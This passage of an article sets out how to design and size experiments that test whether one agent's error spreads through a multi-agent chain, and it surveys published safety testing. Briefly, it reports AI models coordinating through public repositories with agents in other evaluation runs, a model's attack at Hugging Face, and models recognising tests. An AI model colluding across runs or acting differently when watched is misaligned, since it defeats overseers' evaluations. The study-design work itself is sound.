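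Even a clear result would apply most directly to OpenAI's test environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails OpenAI uses in production would have flagged the attack as unsafe. METR did not assess this claim, but it thinks the safety classifiers switched off for the tests would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Running the comparison with those protections on and off would show how much of the danger remains in the systems customers use.

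## A validation study worked out, with sample sizes

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rerun it without the message board. Experimenters can avoid that problem by planning the comparison before they start. A study of three agents in a chain could test the narrow claim that when the first agent makes an error, its message causes the system to fail.

### Five arms

This example uses the refund company's planner, executor and checker. All three can look up the refund policy, but only the planner is required to. Each scenario is a different batch of customers with its own policy. The injected fault is a wrong figure, such as a refund cap of $500 instead of $50.

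The experimenters run every scenario in five arms, or versions of the experiment.

| Arm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task with the same tools and the same total budget |
| Clean chain | Every agent that looks up the policy sees the correct figure |
| Faulted chain | Only the planner sees the wrong figure |
| Restored chain | The planner sees the wrong figure, but the executor receives a plan from a clean run |
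| Shared fault | Every agent that looks up the policy sees the wrong figure |

The most important number is the failure rate of the faulted chain minus that of the restored chain. The planner receives the same wrong figure in both arms, so the difference estimates how much the planner's message raises the failure rate. The restored chain may still fail more often than the clean chain if the planner's error reaches the other agents by another route, such as a note in a customer's file.

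The shared-fault arm measures the damage from common exposure. The single-agent arm tests whether dividing the work causes failures even without an injected error. This comparison is fair only if the single agent can use as many tokens as the three agents combined. In the program-rebuilding tests from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, each agent had a limit of one million tokens, so a team of five could use five times as many as the single agent. That is reasonable for testing what teams can achieve, but in this study it could hide the harm from dividing the work.

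### Replacing one message

In the restored chain, software intercepts the planner's message and replaces it with one the planner wrote for the same scenario when it had the correct policy. The software should also intercept the message in the faulted chain and pass it on unchanged, so that interception can't explain a difference between the chains. The two messages should have the same format and a similar length.

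Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, call this kind of repair a "healed history" and point out that it can create a situation that might never occur in practice. For example, if the planner has already written the $500 cap into a customer's file, the restored chain combines a correct plan with a damaged file. The comparison then measures only the effect of the message, given that file. To measure the full effect of the planner's error, the experimenters would compare the faulted chain with the clean one.

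They could save money by running the planner once, saving the state of the system, and continuing from that point with each message in turn. But a saved state can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states that looked identical to the originals. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, 9 restored runs diverged from the original run. At a 20% failure rate, 20 did. The saved states had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls failed.

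Five copies restored from the same state always agreed, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. A fixed program made the decisions in these runs, and the final grades never changed, so it is unclear how much the problem matters for real agents. Even so, experimenters should compare some restored runs with uninterrupted ones.

Exact replay may not be possible with commercial models. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model, and none of the four pairs of answers they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched. With a hosted model, the experimenters would have to compare failure rates over many runs.

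### What to settle before the first run

The primary outcome is whether the system pays every eligible customer the right amount within the time limit, and pays nobody else. A program can check this from the payment records without interpreting what the agents wrote. Gupta similarly scored agents by the final state of their bookings and orders.

Unfinished runs should count as failures. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found that agents finished 62% to 95% of runs across four scientific tasks. If a wrong plan makes agents run out of time, dropping unfinished runs would hide some of the damage.

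Secondary outcomes include whether the executor and the checker adopted the wrong figure, and whether they had seen the correct one first. Measuring these outcomes requires reading the transcripts, and a language model could do most of that. The researchers should not tell it which arm a transcript came from or what result they expect. The blinding will be imperfect, since a mention of a $500 cap strongly suggests the arm.

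People should label a sample of transcripts without seeing the model's labels. If only a tenth of agents adopt the error, a random sample of 200 transcripts would contain about 20 adoptions, too few to measure how many the model misses. The sample should therefore include extra transcripts from the rarer group, with weights to correct for the oversampling. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a demanding standard for the labeling model in a study they have designed but not run. At least 90% of the errors it reports must be real, and it must find at least 85% of the real ones.

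Scoring errors increase the number of runs a study needs, even when the scorer is fairly good. Suppose the true adoption rates are 10% and 15%, and the scorer detects 90% of adoptions but also reports adoption in 5% of the transcripts where none occurred. The measured rates would be 13.5% and 17.75%. The difference shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4.25, and the number of runs required rises from about 680 per arm to about 1,140.

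The experimenters should use fixed model versions and run the arms in mixed order, so that an unannounced change by a provider affects every arm. They should also test several model families, because an effect measured only in Qwen agents might not exist in Claude agents. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information given to an agent mattered most for the open models from two developers, but the time limit mattered most for Claude Sonnet 5.

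All these choices belong in an analysis plan that the team registers publicly in advance, along with the primary comparison, the sample size and the rules for excluding runs. Otherwise, researchers with five arms, three model families and several outcomes could find an impressive difference somewhere by chance. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, has 216 combinations of model pair, capability and environment, and corrects its significance threshold for all of them. With that correction, detecting a given effect takes about 2.6 times as many runs as a single test. A registered plan with one primary comparison in each of three model families would need only about a third more runs than a single test.

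### Telling 10% from 15%

The sample size depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose a failure rate of 10% in the restored chain and 15% in the faulted chain would matter to the company. The number of independent runs per arm is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p₀*(1 − *p₀*) + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)] / (*p₁* − *p₀*)².

The two *z* values set how often the study may be wrong. A *z*₁ of 1.96 gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, when there is none. A *z*₂ of 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square brackets contain the random variation in the two arms. Here

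*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 683,

or about 680 runs per arm.

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports the same pattern, with about 9 runs per agent to detect an improvement of 2 percentage points and 36 to detect 1 point. Its run counts are much smaller, apparently because each run is a pass through a whole benchmark, which averages over many tasks.

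The results of Yu and colleagues suggest planning for an effect of 2 to 4 points from an error at one agent and at least 16 from one in the shared input. With a baseline failure rate of 10%, detecting such effects would take these numbers of runs:

| Failure rates to distinguish | Independent runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 |
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
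| 10% and 26% | 90 |

A study of 90 runs per arm could therefore detect the common-cause failure but would probably miss the cascade. Even with 680 runs per arm, the chance of detecting a 3-point effect would be only about 41%. A null result from such a study would be weak evidence that the link is harmless.

### Showing that an increase is small

A developer may instead want to show that connecting agents does not make failures much more common. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a very small study would almost never find one. The developer needs to set the largest acceptable increase in advance, then use a non-inferiority test to check whether the data rule out anything larger.

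Suppose that limit is a ratio of 1.5, as in Failure-First's proposal, and that the chain and the single agent both truly fail 10% of the time. The calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [(1 − *p₀*)/*p₀* + (1 − *p₁*)/*p₁*] / (ln 1.5)².

The first value is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because this is a one-sided 5% test. Only an increase counts against the system. With both rates at 10%, the square brackets contain 9 + 9 = 18, and

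*n* = 6.18 × 18 / 0.164 ≈ 677.

This number is almost the same as the one for telling 10% from 15%, but that is a coincidence, and the two differ when the assumptions change. If the true ratio is 1.2 rather than 1, the system is still within the limit, but showing this takes about 2,030 runs per arm because 1.2 is closer to the limit of 1.5. If both failure rates are 2%, it takes about 3,690 runs per arm even with a true ratio of 1. Very reliable systems are the hardest to test against a ratio because failures provide most of the information and these systems produce few of them.

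### Why five runs are not five independent results

These calculations assume that every run is independent, as if each used a new scenario. But researchers repeat scenarios, and some batches of refunds will be harder than others, so runs of the same batch tend to succeed or fail together.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how strong this tendency is. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of total variation that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from an agent's inconsistency on the same task. If *ρ* is 0, repeated runs are as informative as new scenarios. If it is 1, every repeat gives the same result and adds no information.

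With *m* runs per scenario, the number of runs has to grow by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Each arm therefore needs about 2,050 runs instead of 683 independent ones, or 410 scenarios with five runs each.

Ignoring the correlation between runs on the same fact can produce a false finding. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies errors in an agent's own stored notes, compares two kinds of run using 360 runs on only 36 facts. A difference of 10 percentage points looked just significant when the analysis treated all the runs as independent. The correlation was only 0.077, but with ten runs per fact the design effect was 1.69, and the corrected interval included zero. The correction also raised the number of runs required in each group from 97 to 164.

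Results from Wiedmann and colleagues help in choosing a value for *ρ*. They tested 432 configurations of an agent on each task, varying settings such as its model, time limit and instructions, and ran each configuration five times. Among genuine attempts (runs that clearly beat a trivial answer), differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and the remaining 54% or so was noise between runs of the same configuration. With all completed runs included, configurations explained only 39.4%.

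If differences between refund scenarios explained a similar share, *ρ* would be about 0.46. This is a rough guide, because Wiedmann and colleagues compared configurations, not scenarios, and gave single agents a continuous score instead of a pass or fail. The table shows how much the choice of *ρ* matters with five runs per scenario.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Design effect | Scenarios per arm |
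|---|---|---|---|
| 0.077 | Measured in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* | 1.31 | 180 |
| 0.2 | Assumed by Pakhomov and Nijkamp | 1.8 | 250 |
| 0.46 | Suggested by Wiedmann and colleagues' result | 2.84 | 390 |
| 0.5 | A cautious round number | 3 | 410 |

A pilot study should replace these guesses with a measurement. As a rough rule, noisy agents need more repeats and consistent agents need more scenarios. High run-to-run noise makes each result less reliable, but researchers also learn something new from a repeat.

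However, repeated runs cannot replace scenarios. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need 680 scenarios with one run each, about 380 with ten runs each, and about 340 even with unlimited runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also finds diminishing returns from extra runs. One run per scenario requires the fewest runs in total, but the most scenarios to write and check. Five runs per scenario also show whether failures come from a few hard scenarios or occur occasionally in most of them.

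### Using the same scenarios in every arm

The figure of 410 assumes that each arm has its own scenarios. Running the same scenarios in all five arms makes the comparison more precise, because a batch of refunds that is hard in the restored chain is probably hard in the faulted chain too. If *r* is the correlation between the two arms' underlying failure rates across scenarios, the number of scenarios is roughly

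683 × [*ρ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *ρ*)/*m*].

With *ρ* = 0.5 and five runs, the study needs 410 scenarios when *r* is 0 but only about 140 when *r* is 0.8. If *r* is 0.8, the researchers could instead keep all 410 scenarios and detect a difference of about 3 points rather than 5. A 3-point difference is closer to the effects that Yu and colleagues measured for an error at one agent.

Counting on this saving before a pilot would be risky, because the fault may do a lot of damage in some scenarios and none in others, which lowers *r*. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) handles this by calculating the intraclass correlation from the paired differences, so it reflects how much the effect varies between tasks.

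It is easy to misjudge how small a difference a planned study can detect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's proposed study would use 288 saved states from 144 tasks, with three repetitions per arm. In an early draft, they claimed that it could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, but they later corrected this to 8 to 10.

Simple formulas also fail when there are few independent groups. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had only 12 clusters of agents. The usual formulas would have overstated its power, so the researchers simulated their whole analysis 1,000 times for each possible effect. A study of message boards would have the same problem because each board counts as one observation.

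With 410 scenarios, five runs and five arms, the refund study needs 10,250 runs per model family, or 30,750 for three families. If *r* is 0.8 and the researchers cut the number of scenarios to 140, the study would need 10,500 runs for all three. Wiedmann and colleagues ran more than 18,000, so a study of this size is within reach of a well-funded team. Gupta's benchmark had 1,280 runs, with two runs of each of 20 tasks in every condition. On unaltered tasks, one of his agent designs succeeded 97.5% of the time and the other 96.3%, which matches a difference of one success in 80 runs.

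### Judging an invented result

Suppose the researchers run the full study on one model family and get these failure rates:

| Arm | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 9% |
| Clean chain | 10% |
| Faulted chain | 18% |
| Restored chain | 11% |
| Shared fault | 31% |

Each arm has 2,050 runs, equivalent to about 683 independent runs if the correlation is 0.5. The intervals below are based on that smaller number and don't account for any precision gained by using the same scenarios in every arm, so they are probably a little too wide.

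They should start with the absolute change. The planner's message raised the failure rate by 7 points, from 11% to 18%, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 10.7 points. This is good evidence of a cascade, because only the message differed between the two arms. But the increase applies only to tasks in which the planner sees a wrong figure. If that happens in 2% of the company's real tasks, the link adds about 14 failures per 10,000 tasks. The experiment can't measure how often it happens, because the researchers injected the fault every time.

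The ratio is 1.64, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.14. The researchers can therefore rule out a ratio of 1, but they can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 1.5. The ratio for the clean chain compared with the single agent is 1.11. The chain passes a limit of 1.5 under a one-sided 5% test, which gives an upper bound of 1.46, but fails under a one-sided 2.5% test, which gives 1.54. Because the researchers registered the test, they could not choose the one that gave the result they preferred.

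Suppose the planner, executor and checker fail 3%, 4% and 3% of the time when each works alone on correct input, and any one failure ruins the task. If these failures were independent, the system would fail in 9.7% of runs, which is the independence baseline. The clean chain fails in 10%, so there is no sign that ordinary errors are multiplying. The faulted chain exceeds the baseline by 8.3 points, but the shared-fault arm exceeds it by 21.3 without any error needing to pass between agents, so only the comparison with the restored chain shows that the message is responsible.

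A count of failures doesn't measure their severity. If the average failure costs $40 in the restored chain and $210 in the faulted chain, the expected loss rises from $4.40 to $37.80 per run. The loss is almost nine times as large, although failures are only 1.64 times as common. A few huge payments could dominate these averages, so the researchers should also report the largest losses and an interval for the average.

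To see whether the effect depends on the topology, they might add a connection that sends the correct policy straight to the checker. Suppose the message now raises the failure rate by only 2 points, from 11% to 13%, with an interval from −1.4 to 5.4. The effect is no longer significant, but that alone doesn't show that the connection reduced it. The estimated reduction is 5 points, from 7 to 2, with an interval from about −0.1 to 10.1, which includes zero. The connection looks promising, but a larger test would be worth running before the company relies on it.

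Finally, the researchers repeat the study when the developer releases a new model. The effect is now 3 points, from 10% to 13%, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. The new model may have no problem, or it may be almost as vulnerable as the old one.

A fair conclusion is that the planner's message caused a moderate and expensive cascade in the original chain, and that a wrong figure in the shared policy was more dangerous. The company should protect the policy document first. Adding the connection to the checker is also reasonable if it is cheap, but the company shouldn't claim that it works.

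### What developers and official bodies test now

Published tests of multi-agent systems mostly measure what teams of agents can do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's short list of multi-agent evaluations in system cards omits the multi-agent BrowseComp result in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. BrowseComp tests how well agents find obscure information online. The multi-agent score was 86.57% after a correction, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent.

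In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports testing teams of 5 and 10 agents that could message one another, and a lead agent that could create helpers. On BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent, and worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens. It also cost more. These results can help someone choose between a fast system and a cheap one, but they don't show what happens when one of the ten agents is wrong. The card includes no multi-agent tests under its headings for agentic safety and alignment.

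The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes agentic safety tests of malicious coding and computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions and respecting warnings. Prompt injection tests are relevant to cascades because malicious instructions can arrive in a message from a compromised agent. But these tests would have to continue past the first agent to show whether the compromise spreads.

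OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a newer test that clearly relates to the July incident. It checks whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot (a deliberately planted temptation) during difficult ExploitGym problems. This tests an agent's willingness to cheat when it is stuck, but not the influence of other agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Opus 5's hacking ability and alignment, and Anthropic includes the results in the model's card. AISI has also reported how agents affect one another, but its evidence came from an incident during cybersecurity testing. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

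### Why larger studies are difficult

The AISI incident shows why the refund study needs to keep its runs separate. If agents in one run can leave messages for agents in another, the runs are no longer independent, and the design effect won't correct for this because the messages can cross scenarios and arms. For example, an agent in the faulted chain might warn agents in the clean chain about the wrong figure. The experimenters need sealed environments that they reset after every run, with no shared accounts or storage. They also need a simulated payment system, so that an experiment on harmful errors can't make real payments. Building all this for hundreds of realistic scenarios could take more work than running them.

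Cost is also an obstacle. If each run cost $2, the full study of three model families would cost about $61,500, excluding pay for writing scenarios and labeling transcripts. Using ten agents would multiply the cost, and rarer failures would increase it even more. Researchers can reduce the cost by running a small pilot and then concentrating on the faulted and restored chains, whose difference is the hardest to measure.

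Access to models and evaluation data is harder to get. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses, says that much of the leading laboratories' evaluation data remains private. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells testing and was announcing its own public tracker, but METR met a similar barrier when OpenAI restricted access to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. Gray Swan's tracker publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including prompt injection and reward hacking. These public results could help researchers choose baseline rates for a multi-agent study, though they can't show how an agent will respond to another agent's mistake.

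Models may also recognise that they are in a test. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. If this makes agents more careful in every arm, all the failure rates will be too low, and the difference between arms may not hold outside the laboratory. It would be worse if the injected error looked artificial, because agents might then become suspicious only in the faulted chain, and the study would underestimate the cascade.

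The researchers can copy the injected errors from real mistakes and compare how often agents mention being tested in each arm. Equal numbers would be mildly reassuring, but thezvi points out that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without mentioning it. A company could also compare the clean chain's failure rate with that of the same system in ordinary use. If the system fails much more often in ordinary use on similar tasks, the test fails to capture something about those conditions, and its estimate of the cascade is less trustworthy too.
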